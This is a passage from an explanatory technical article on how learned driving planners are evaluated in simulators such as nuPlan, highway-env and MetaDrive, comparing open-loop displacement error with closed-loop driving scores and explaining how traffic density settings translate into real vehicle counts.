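# Testing learned driving planners across traffic density, lane count and road layout: what the results can and cannot show

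## Planners, scenarios and scores

The planner of an automated car is the program that chooses where the car goes next and how fast. It sits between perception, which detects and tracks other road users, and control, which turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake. A learned planner replaces some or all of the hand-written logic with a model trained on recorded driving or on simulated practice. Researchers usually test a learned planner in simulation first. They often run it on a highway, a merge, a roundabout and an intersection, each at several traffic densities, and call it "robust" if its scores stay level. Whether that label is justified depends on what information the simulator gave the planner, how the other cars behaved and what the score measured.

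### What a planner receives and returns

In a simulated test, the planner controls one car, the ego vehicle, and the simulator moves everything else. Motional built nuPlan, a widely used test bench, from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. According to the nuPlan documentation (2023), the planner gets a map, a route, the ego vehicle's own position, and the positions of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and objects such as traffic cones over the past two seconds. It must return a trajectory, which is a list of timed positions and headings covering at least the next eight seconds. A controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow this trajectory, and a simple model of car motion moves the ego vehicle forward by a tenth of a second. The planner then gets the new scene. A run lasts up to 15 seconds.

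Some planners return a control action directly, without first producing a trajectory. *RAD-LAD*, a 2026 paper on planning with language supervision, gives CaRL as an example. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator in which the planner works this way. The planner receives a fixed block of numbers: seven for the ego vehicle, eight for each of the 31 nearest road users and seven for each of 128 visible stretches of road. It outputs one choice of acceleration and steering, or of the rate at which acceleration changes. The fixed input matters for tests in heavy traffic because the planner receives no data on road users beyond the nearest 31.

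### Rule-based, learned and hybrid planners

A rule-based planner follows logic that engineers wrote down. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) splits the job into choosing a path and choosing the speed along it. Suppose a car is parked in the lane and a slower one is moving further ahead. A path search such as A\* lays a grid of half-metre cells over the road, blocks the cells too close to the parked car, and finds the path with the lowest total penalty through the rest. A speed search then plots distance along that path against time, blocks every combination that would bring the ego vehicle too close to the moving car's forecast position, and looks for the speed profile with the lowest penalty. The ego vehicle may then follow, yield, stop or pass first.

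One rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, appears in nearly every comparison on nuPlan. According to *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), it takes the centre line of the lane, adds copies shifted one metre to either side, and pairs each of these lines with five target speeds to make 15 candidates. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores it with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, and follows the one with the highest score. If that candidate is predicted to collide within two seconds, the car brakes hard instead. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes.

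Behavioural cloning, the plain form of imitation learning, trains a model on recordings of human driving to produce what the driver did in each scene. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) also counts inverse reinforcement learning as imitation. In that method, the model infers a reward that would explain the human's choices, and the planner searches for trajectories that score highly on it. The usual problem with cloning is covariate shift. A small error puts the ego vehicle somewhere no recorded driver was, which makes the next output a little worse, and the errors compound.

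A reinforcement-learned planner learns in a simulator by adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, so it needs no recordings of good driving to copy. The simplest reward that Distelzweig and colleagues use covers only avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal. They train by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars in a scene. They found that policies trained this way did not generalise to traffic that behaves differently.

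Hybrids combine these approaches in different ways. In *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), PDM-Closed and a planner built around a learned model each propose a trajectory. A checker discards any trajectory predicted to cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring function chooses between those that remain. If none remain, the car makes an emergency stop. Distelzweig and colleagues instead let PDM-Closed drive until all 15 of its candidate trajectories score zero, then hand over to a reinforcement-learned policy. In either design, similar scores across conditions may come more from the rules than from the learned part, so they are weak evidence that the learned part generalises.

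### Four road layouts

The four layouts correspond to four tasks in highway-env, a small open-source simulator maintained by the Farama Foundation. The *Highway* task puts the ego vehicle on a straight road, by default with four lanes and 50 other vehicles, and rewards it for driving fast without colliding. The difficulty is in overtaking, which requires a gap in the next lane that is long enough and will still be there a moment later.

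In Farama's *Merge*, the ego vehicle is already on the main road and has to keep its speed up while making room for cars from the ramp. The overview page, Farama's *Environments*, instead describes the ego vehicle joining the highway from the ramp. The two tasks differ in difficulty because a car on the ramp runs out of road if it finds no gap, while a car on the main road can usually keep going. A reported "merge" score therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two cars the planner was driving.

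At a roundabout, a car must enter a moving stream of traffic, hold or change lane inside it, and leave at the right exit. Farama's *Roundabout* handles the route automatically, and the planner controls speed and lane changes. At an intersection the paths cross, so the planner must decide whether to go before or after the other car. Farama's *Intersection* has no traffic lights, and the planner controls only speed, with targets of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. According to the *Intersection* page, the other cars sometimes crash into each other and block the way because of a fault in how older versions detected neighbouring vehicles. If the ego vehicle gets stuck behind such a crash, the result doesn't show that its planner handles intersections badly.

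The highway and intersection tasks differ both in the road and in what the planner is allowed to do, so a difference in score between them cannot be attributed to the road alone. Each simulated layout is also only one example of a type that varies widely. *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019), a collection of real traffic recordings, includes roundabouts with yield signs and with stop signs, and intersections with signals or with one-way, two-way and all-way stops.

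### Open-loop tests and displacement error

An open-loop test compares the planned path with the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene. The ego vehicle follows the recording whatever the planner returns, so a bad plan at one moment does not affect the next scene.

The usual measure is displacement error. Write $p_i$ for the planned position at the $i$-th of $N$ time steps and $r_i$ for the recorded one. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

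$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i-r_i\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert p_N-r_N\rVert$$

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance in metres. The same formulas serve motion prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go. A forecasting model often gives several answers, since a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight. The minimum ADE over $K$ forecasts keeps only the best of them:

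$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\mathrm{ADE}_k$$

In a simple example, a car drives straight ahead and is 10, 20 and 30 metres along the road after one, two and three seconds. One forecast has it braking, at 9, 17 and 22 metres. The errors are 1, 3 and 8 metres, so the average error (ADE) is 4 metres and the final error (FDE) is 8. Another forecast has the car moving at the right speed but drifting sideways by 0, 1.5 and 3 metres, which gives an ADE of 1.5 metres and an FDE of 3. The minimum ADE of the two forecasts is 1.5 metres, even if the model assigned braking a much higher probability. Choosing the better forecast requires knowing what the car did, but a planner has to choose a single path before the outcome is known.

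Published values also depend on scoring conventions that are easy to miss. Look scored the learned planner in the driving model UniAD under two common definitions, using the same data. Taking the error at one, two and three seconds gave 0.947 metres, while averaging the error up to each of those times gave 0.648 metres.

### Closed-loop tests and the other cars

A closed-loop test carries out the plan in simulation. If the planner brakes late, the ego vehicle is closer to the car in front at the next step, and the planner has to continue from there. Drift that an open-loop test would not show can therefore lead to a simulated crash.

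The simulator must also move the other road users. With log replay, they repeat their recorded movements, which is realistic as long as the ego vehicle does roughly what the human driver did. If it stops earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle, using either a fixed rule or a trained model. In nuPlan's reactive mode, only the vehicles respond. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording, because Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, judged their behaviour too hard to model. The choice of traffic can change scores considerably. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), changing the reactive traffic lowered the scores of rule-based planners and raised those of learned ones.

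The fixed rule is nearly always the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration as

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\Bigl(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\Bigr),\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

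Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is the speed its driver would like, and $s$ is the gap to the car ahead. On an empty road the last term vanishes, so the car starts off with acceleration $a$ and accelerates less as it nears $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$ (usually 4) sets how late this easing comes. The last term slows the car, depending on how the actual gap compares with a desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a following distance that grows with speed (the time gap $T$ times $v$), and an extra allowance when the car is closing on the one ahead at a rate $\Delta v$. The constant $b$ is a comfortable braking rate.

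Dauner and colleagues list these values for nuPlan's IDM planner: $s_0$ = 1 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $a$ = 1 m/s² and $b$ = 3 m/s². With these values, a car travelling at 10 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 20 metres to its leader, responds differently depending on the leader's speed. If the leader is also travelling at 10 m/s, the desired gap is 16 metres and the car accelerates gently, at 0.16 m/s². If the leader is travelling at 6 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 27.5 metres and the car brakes at 1.1 m/s².

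"IDM traffic" can differ between simulators. Farama's *Behavior* gives highway-env's defaults as a standstill distance of 10 metres, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a braking rate of 5 m/s². With those values, the car in the example would brake even behind a leader travelling at the same speed. The IDM formula also covers only one lane and does not include steering. nuPlan's IDM cars keep to the centre of their lane. highway-env adds a second rule, MOBIL, under which a car changes lane if doing so gains it enough acceleration and does not force the car behind it in the new lane to brake too hard.

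### How nuPlan scores a closed-loop run

The simplest closed-loop measure is the success rate, the share of runs that finish without a collision or another stated failure. nuPlan grades more finely. Some terms multiply the whole score, so that one serious failure can wipe it out, and the rest enter a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{m}\text{score}_m\times\frac{\sum_{w}\text{weight}_w\,\text{score}_w}{\sum_{w}\text{weight}_w}$$

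Dauner and colleagues give the formula in this form. Karnchanachari and colleagues print it without dividing by the sum of the weights, which is 16. Without that division, the result would not stay between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows an invented run in which the ego vehicle covers a little less ground than the human did, speeds slightly, and brakes once hard enough to break a comfort limit.

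| Term | How it enters | Value | Invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 after hitting one static object; otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Drivable area | multiplier | 0 if the car leaves it, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Driving direction | multiplier | 0.5 after more than 2 m against oncoming traffic, 0 after more than 6 m, otherwise 1 | 1 |
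| Making progress | multiplier | 0 below 20% of the human's progress, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Progress along the route | weight 5 | share of the human's progress, at most 1 | 0.90 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | falls from 1 with the size and length of the violation | 0.95 |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 1 if the car respects every limit, otherwise 0 | 0 |

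The weighted terms add up to 5 + 4.5 + 3.8 + 0 = 13.3. Dividing by 16 gives 0.831, and since every multiplier is 1, the run scores 83.1 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Clipping a traffic cone would have cut the score to 41.6, and hitting a cyclist would have cut it to 0. Time to collision, the time left until impact if everyone kept their speed and heading, is scored all or nothing. A single dip to 0.94 seconds, even without contact, would have lowered the run's score to 51.9.

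A collision counts as "at fault" if the ego vehicle drives into something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front, or sideswipes one while changing lanes or crossing an intersection. The planner loses no points if another car runs into the back of the ego vehicle. This is sensible under log replay, where the car behind cannot brake in response, but it also means that needless stops on a busy road may have milder consequences in the score than in real traffic.

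A competent human driver can score below 100. Le Large and colleagues report a score of 93.53 for the recorded human driving on a common set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, with log replay for the other cars. The human drivers lose points partly because they speed.

A planner's final score is the mean over all its runs, so it doesn't show how failures are distributed. A score of 90 can come from ten runs that each scored 90, or from nine perfect runs and one in which the planner hit a pedestrian. The two planners that Le Large and colleagues combine each average above 92 on those 1,118 scenarios, but each caused 25 at-fault collisions.

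### What "robust" can mean

In the weakest sense, a robust planner is one that works in the conditions tested. Closed-loop runs in those conditions can support this claim directly if there are enough of them to estimate the failure rate precisely.

People often make the stronger claim that the planner also works between or beyond the tested conditions, for example at a density halfway between two tested ones, or on a three-lane road after tests with two lanes and four. Evidence for this has to come from held-out conditions, which the developers used in neither training nor tuning, and not from more runs in the tested ones. Karnchanachari and colleagues ran such a test with UrbanDriver, an imitation-learned planner, which they trained only on Las Vegas. In closed loop with reactive traffic, it scored 0.57 (on a scale of 0 to 1) in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore,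 where traffic keeps to the left. Nobody could have predicted the Singapore score from the Las Vegas one. Some of the drop may reflect harder streets rather than unfamiliar ones, since the comparison did not include planners trained in each of the other cities.

Showing that a planner is safe on real roads requires crash rates from actual driving over long distances, or at least good grounds for thinking that failures in the simulator match failures outside it. nuPlan's recordings leave out heavy rain and night driving. Its planners also work from object positions that Motional labelled afterwards, more accurately than a moving car can detect them. A planner could therefore score 100 on every run without being tested in those conditions or with a pedestrian whom the sensors missed.

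## Choosing what to measure: forecast error or driving outcome

Researchers use "planning error" for two quantities. One is the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took, which an open-loop test measures. The other is how badly the drive went when the simulator carried out the plan, measured by collisions, departures from the road or lack of progress. The two can rank the same planners in opposite orders, and one can fall while the other rises as traffic gets denser.

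### The 2023 comparison on Val14

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues provide the best-known evidence in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They assembled Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with up to 100 from each of 14 types, and ran each planner on it in both open and closed loop.

nuPlan's open-loop score converts forecast error into a number from 0 to 100, where higher is better. It combines the average and final errors in position and heading, up to eight seconds ahead. In the weights that Karnchanachari and colleagues list, heading counts twice as much as position. A scenario scores zero if the planned path strays too far from the human's.

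| Planner | Kind | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, log replay | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned, sees only the route and its own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
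| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed plus a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of any planner and the worst closed-loop score under log replay. Across the first six rows, the two scores have a rank correlation of −0.89, where −1 would mean that they rank the planners in exactly opposite orders.

The last row is the simplest example of the mismatch. The recorded human path has no forecast error, yet in reactive traffic it scores 12 points less than PDM-Closed. The reactive cars do not move as the original ones did, so a path that was safe in the original traffic now runs into some of them. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) repeated this run and reports that the collision part of the score fell from 98.8 under log replay to 85.6 in reactive traffic.

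The individual scores are less stable than the overall pattern. A poster by the same group, *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*, gives Urban Driver 76 in open loop and 44 in closed loop, and PDM-Closed 44 and 92. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the nuPlan team's version of Urban Driver scored 86 in open loop and about 70 in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues attribute the difference to training data and settings. Each score therefore applies to one trained model, and a gap of a few points between two designs may be due more to training than to design.

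### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

The plain IDM planner follows the centre line of its lane at one target speed. Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed made it too aggressive in some scenarios and too slow in others. At every step, PDM-Closed chooses among 15 candidates, which combine three parallel lines with five target speeds from 20 to 100% of the speed limit. It forecasts the other road users by assuming each keeps its present speed and direction. It simulates the candidates with the kind of controller and car model that nuPlan uses, so it scores the path the car would actually take.

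Suppose a parked van juts into the right side of the lane. The candidates on the centre line and to the right stop behind it and make less progress. The five on the left get past, and the planner picks the fastest safe one. Most of the score comes from IDM and the simulate-and-choose step. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 with both the sideways shifts and the choice of speeds, 89 without the shifts, and 88 without the choice of speeds.

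PDM-Closed's forecasts of other road users are crude, but better ones hardly help. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) replaced them with the other cars' true future movements, and the closed-loop score under log replay rose only from 92.84 to 93.80. A motion-prediction model could therefore cut its displacement error a great deal without making this planner drive noticeably better. Removing the forecasts entirely lowered the score to 41.07, although Dauner and colleagues measured a much smaller drop, to 86, in their own version of the no-forecast test with reactive traffic.

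### Why the centre line is enough to forecast well

PDM-Open is a small neural network that outputs a path for the next eight seconds. Its inputs are the centre line for the next 120 metres and the ego vehicle's position, speed and acceleration over the past two seconds. It receives no information about other vehicles, pedestrians or obstacles.

Dauner and colleagues tested how a network's open-loop score changed with its inputs. It scored 69 with only the ego vehicle's current motion, 72 with the past two seconds of motion added, and 85 with the centre line added instead. Drivers mostly stay in their lane and keep roughly their present speed, so the centre line gives the shape of the path and the current speed gives the distance along it. The rare moments when a driver brakes for somebody have little effect on an average over many scenes but a large effect on a collision count.

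### How the two scores come apart

Errors add up only in closed loop, where each plan starts from where the last one left the car. Dauner and colleagues show a scenario in which PDM-Open, after half a second of simulation, extends its own small error and eventually drives off the road. Timing errors can also add up. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds this makes almost no difference, but over a whole route the planner can miss a green light, wait through the red one, be penalized for slow driving and finally run out of time.

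A safe plan can also differ from what the human did. In the scenario where PDM-Open drives off the road, the IDM planner takes a different lane from the human driver and stays on the road. It gets a high closed-loop score but a low open-loop one, because the open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human's driving.

The two scores also depend on different stretches of the plan. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each planned path, while the open-loop score covers eight. PDM-Hybrid takes advantage of this by keeping PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and letting a learned module adjust the rest. This raises the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drives. When Dauner and colleagues let the module adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic dropped from 92 to 58.

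Cutting the IDM planner's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² had a similar effect, raising the open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowering the reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54. These two experiments are better evidence than the ranking of planners because each changed only one setting, though they are not enough to establish a general rule.

### Learned planners since 2023

In 2023, a rule-based planner beat every learned one in closed loop. That is no longer true. CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues built, learns by reinforcement and earns reward only for completing its route. A collision ends the practice run, and lesser faults such as speeding shrink the reward. After 500 million simulated steps it came within two points of PDM-Closed, and it needs 14 milliseconds per decision against 104. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CarPLAN*, and Le Large and colleagues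 report further results on Val14:

| Planner | Kind | Log replay | Reactive traffic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | Le Large and colleagues |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 | Jaeger and colleagues |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 | Le Large and colleagues |
| CarPLAN | imitation | 91.4 | 84.6 | Yun and colleagues |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | Le Large and colleagues |
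| CaRL | reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 | Jaeger and colleagues |
| GIGAFLOW | reinforcement | – | 93.8 | Le Large and colleagues |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | Le Large and colleagues |

GIGAFLOW, which uses no rules and whose code is not public, beats PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. The imitation planners lose six to nine points when the other cars react, while CaRL loses less than one. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the imitation planners' drop to training on recordings, in which nobody reacts to the ego vehicle. The gap is narrowing. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports a gain of 4.73 points over Diffusion Planner in reactive traffic.

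The trade-off between the two scores has also weakened. Across the eight learned planners that Yun and colleagues list, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score under log replay is about +0.6. The correlation was −0.8 among the four learned planners in the 2023 comparison, so leaving out the rule-based planners does not explain the change. Yun and colleagues' own planner scores 89.5 in open loop and 91.4 in closed loop. But a good open-loop score still does not guarantee a good closed-loop score. In the same list, PDM-Open scores 85.9 in open loop and 50.2 in closed loop, while Diffusion Planner scores 76.2 and 89.9.

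### How well cheaper tests predict closed-loop results

Closed-loop simulation is slow, especially when the simulator renders camera images, so researchers have looked for a faster test that ranks planners the same way. NAVSIM is the most widely used. The planner plans once from a recorded scene, and the simulator carries out that plan for four seconds while the other cars repeat their recorded movements. The score resembles nuPlan's, with collisions and road departures as multipliers. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop testing because the planner never has to respond to the consequences of its plan.

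Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They rendered new scenes in advance, with the car up to two metres to the side of the human's position and at various distances along the road. The planner plans again from these scenes, and those nearest to where its first plan ended count most, which tests whether it can recover from its own errors. Across 83 planners, displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The correlation was 0.83 with one simulated stage and 0.89 with two. All 83 planners were variants of five basic designs, and the pseudo-simulation score shares several terms with the closed-loop score, so the correlation may be weaker for a new design or a different simulator.

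Wang and colleagues compared results across simulators. They collected published results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes and reactive traffic. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for faults. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the seven pairs in their table give −0.14, which is weaker still. For eight planners with NAVSIM scores, the correlation between those scores and driving score was 0.90.

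One exception is SafeDrive, which had the best NAVSIM marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road and came third there overall, but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to its caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as slow driving. The 0.90 is a rough figure, because it comes from eight planners that also differ in sensors and training data. It is good enough for discarding weak candidates but too imprecise for choosing between two strong ones.

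NAVSIM's original score also gives no weight to driving direction, a gap unrelated to feedback. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) made 42 pairs of trajectories that matched in every scored respect, except that one of each pair drove against traffic for 8.8 metres on average. The mean scores differed by about 0.00002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Displacement error is more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo work in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models grew, though the relationship did not hold between families. A small reduction in displacement error may still not improve driving. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cut displacement error on recorded scenes from 0.65 to 0.55 metres. When the same mechanism was added to a different planner on Bench2Drive, the driving score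 rose by an average of 0.6 points over three training runs, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 1.67.

### How denser traffic can lower the error and raise the crash rate

A hypothetical planner drives 10% faster than the cars around it and ignores the gap ahead, but has no other faults. The human driver in the recording kept pace with the traffic. Cars are five metres long, and a run lasts 15 seconds.

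| | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per kilometre of lane | 20 | 100 |
| Speed of traffic | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Gap to the car ahead | 45 m | 5 m |
| Error after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds | 2, 4, 6, 8 m | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 m |
| Average displacement error (ADE) | 5 m | 1.25 m |
| Final displacement error (FDE) | 8 m | 2 m |
| Time until it hits the car ahead | 22.5 s | 10 s |
| Result of the closed-loop run | no collision | collision |

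The error falls to a quarter in dense traffic, and the planner crashes. Write $e$ for the fraction by which it drives too fast, $v$ for the speed of traffic and $s$ for the gap. Then

$$\text{error after } t \text{ seconds}=e\,v\,t \qquad\qquad \text{time until collision}=\frac{s/v}{e}$$

The error depends on speed, but whether the planner crashes depends on the time gap $s/v$, which shrinks from 2.25 seconds in light traffic to 1 second in dense traffic. In a 15-second run, this planner hits the car ahead whenever the initial time gap is below 1.5 seconds. If 10% of runs in light traffic and 60% of runs in dense traffic start that close, the success rate drops from 90% to 40%. A researcher who looked only at displacement error would conclude that the planner copes better with dense traffic.

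Dividing the error by the distance travelled removes the effect of speed, and in the example it gives 10% at both densities. This describes the forecast more fairly but still doesn't reflect the collisions. Researchers can also compare the planner's error at each density with the error of a simple forecast that assumes constant speed. If both errors fall by the same proportion, the slower traffic probably explains the drop.

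### What each measure supports when conditions change

Displacement error can show that one planner imitated the human driver's path more closely than another on the recorded scenes. Comparing it between densities or road types requires a correction for speed, and even then it is not evidence about safety. A closed-loop score is evidence about driving, but only in the simulated conditions, and it combines outcomes that can move in opposite directions. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) gives an example from 36 simulated routes. Removing the term that rewarded progress cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the driving score fell from 63.6 to 53.1 because the car completed fewer routes. Similarly, the score could stay the same from light to dense traffic if better progress offset an increase in collisions, so a test across conditions should report collisions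 and progress separately for each condition.

Closed-loop scores also depend on how the simulator carries out a plan. Zhu and colleagues found cases in which further training raised a planner's closed-loop score under one method of turning plans into motion and lowered it under another. Rankings can also change between closed-loop tests. Look compared sixteen textbook planners. The best on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in which the planners relied on a learned model's perception, scored 81.6 on Val14, where another planner scored 90.0.

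Testing in new places can change both planners' scores and their ranking. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), PDM-Closed's score fell from 92.84 on Val14 to 48.07 across five sets of city scenes, and Diffusion Planner's fell from 89.87 to 37.49, both under log replay. The recorded human path still scored 90.71, so the new scenes were drivable. PDM-Closed scored higher than Diffusion Planner on four of the five sets, but on the other it scored 27.22 to Diffusion Planner's 49.16.

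## Setting traffic density and reading its effect

Researchers often report results at "low, medium and high" density, or at densities 1, 2 and 3. In many simulators these are settings in the code rather than vehicles per kilometre, and the same setting can produce different traffic on different roads. Readers have to convert the settings into common units before they can attribute a change in score to density.

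### From a setting to vehicles per kilometre

At the start of a run, highway-env places the cars one at a time. Each goes into a randomly chosen lane, ahead of every car already on the road. According to highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, the distance from one car to the next, whichever lanes they are in, is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{\text{density}}\times(12+\text{speed})\times e^{-\text{lanes}/8}\ \text{metres}$$

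with a random variation of up to 10% either way. The speed limit in the *Highway* task of highway-env is 30 m/s, and the other cars start at 70 to 80% of it, or 22.5 m/s on average. On four lanes at density 2, the gap is therefore ½ × 34.5 × 0.607, or about 10.5 metres. A kilometre of road then holds about 96 cars, which is 24 per lane.

| Lanes | Density setting | Gap between successive cars | Vehicles per km of road | Vehicles per km of lane |
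|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (default) | 20.9 m | 48 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 10.5 m | 96 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 9.2 m | 108 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.4 m | 135 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.2 m | 162 | 32.5 |

Several research groups compare planners on three of these combinations: four lanes at density 2, five lanes at density 2.5, and five lanes at density 3. The same three were used for DiLu, a planner built on a language model. Between four lanes at density 2 and five lanes at density 3, the density setting rises by 50%, while the number of vehicles rises by 36% per kilometre of lane and by 70% per kilometre of road.

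Adding a lane changes the traffic even if the density setting stays the same. Going from four lanes to five at density 2 raises the total from 96 to 108 vehicles per kilometre of road but lowers the number per lane from 24 to 22. A planner that scores better on five lanes may have benefited from the thinner traffic in each lane, the extra lane to move into, or both.

The density setting fixes only the starting layout. The cars then accelerate, brake and change lanes, so the density around the ego vehicle can become very different from its starting value. The simulator places the ego vehicle first, so it starts behind all the others. With the default of 50 other cars, the traffic ahead stretches for about 1,050 metres on four lanes at density 1, but only about 310 metres on five lanes at density 3. A planner that drives more slowly than the traffic can drop behind it and finish the run on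 an empty road.

Some runs also start with very little room between cars. On five lanes at density 3, the next car is in the ego vehicle's lane in one run out of five. The two cars' centres are then about 6.2 metres apart, and since cars are five metres long, the gap between them is about 1.2 metres. The ego vehicle starts at 25 m/s and the car in front at 21 to 24 m/s, so if the planner does nothing, they collide after roughly half a second. Researchers should count crashes in the first two or three seconds separately, because they may reflect how the simulator placed the cars more than how the planner drives in heavy traffic.

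### Vehicle counts and inflows

MetaDrive, an open-source simulator that assembles roads from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and intersections, also has a traffic density setting. Its documentation warns that this value has no obvious relationship to the number of vehicles. In its example with ten generated maps, a value of 0.1 produced 8.0 vehicles on average and 0.5 produced 43.4. These are totals for whole maps, which differ in length and number of lanes.

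The number of moving vehicles also depends on MetaDrive's traffic mode. By default, the other vehicles stand still until the ego vehicle comes near, and disappear when they reach their destinations. In another mode, they drive from the start and re-enter the map after each trip. Two tests with the same density value can therefore give the planner quite different traffic.

Other researchers set the inflow, the number of vehicles that enter the road per hour. Flow equals density times speed, so similar inflows can produce very different densities. In the earlier example of a planner that drives 10% too fast, each lane carries 1,440 vehicles per hour in light traffic and 1,800 in dense traffic. The density is five times as high, but the flow is only 25% higher. Once a jam forms, flow can fall while density rises.

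Whatever setting a simulator uses, researchers can measure the traffic during the run. If they reported the average number of vehicles per kilometre of lane near the ego vehicle and the average speed of those vehicles, readers could compare tests from different simulators.

### How density changes the driving task

Higher density most directly shortens the gaps between vehicles, which leaves less time to notice that the car ahead is braking. If traffic moves at 22.5 m/s, the average time gap to the car ahead is 1.6 seconds on four lanes at density 2, 1.4 seconds on five lanes at density 2.5 and 1.1 seconds on five lanes at density 3. Lane changes also become harder. A planner that requires one second of clearance in front and behind needs a gap of 50 metres at that speed. At the start of a run, about 24% of the gaps within a lane are at least that long on four lanes at density 2, compared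 with about 16% on five lanes at density 3.

More traffic means more conflicts where paths cross. If a car waiting to enter a roundabout needs a four-second opening, and circulating vehicles pass its entry at random moments, 72% of the intervals between them are long enough at 300 vehicles per hour, but only 19% are at 1,500. A cautious planner therefore waits longer in heavier traffic, while one that accepts shorter openings takes more risks.

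A third effect comes from the limit on how many nearby vehicles a planner receives data on. With a limit of ten, the data would cover about 105 metres in each direction on highway-env's four lanes at density 1, but only 31 metres on five lanes at density 3, which a car at 22.5 m/s covers in 1.4 seconds. In that denser traffic, the limit of 31 road users in Distelzweig and colleagues' simulator would extend the distance to about 95 metres. A planner with a low limit might fail in dense traffic because it lacks data on a queue ahead. A researcher could test this by raising the limit and retraining the planner without changing the traffic.

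Denser traffic can also make driving easier by lowering speeds. Braking at 5 m/s², a vehicle needs 51 metres to stop from 22.5 m/s but only 10 metres from 10 m/s. Slow traffic gives a planner more time for each decision and makes collisions milder. In a run of fixed duration, the ego vehicle also covers less road and meets fewer situations in which it could fail. The net effect of density therefore depends on the road, the planner and how much the traffic slows.

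### Forecast error at a roundabout

In *CARLA-Round*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how traffic affects motion prediction on a single-lane roundabout in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. They combined five levels of traffic inflow with five kinds of weather to make 25 conditions. Every traffic level occurs in every kind of weather, so a difference between traffic levels cannot simply be due to one of them having more rain.

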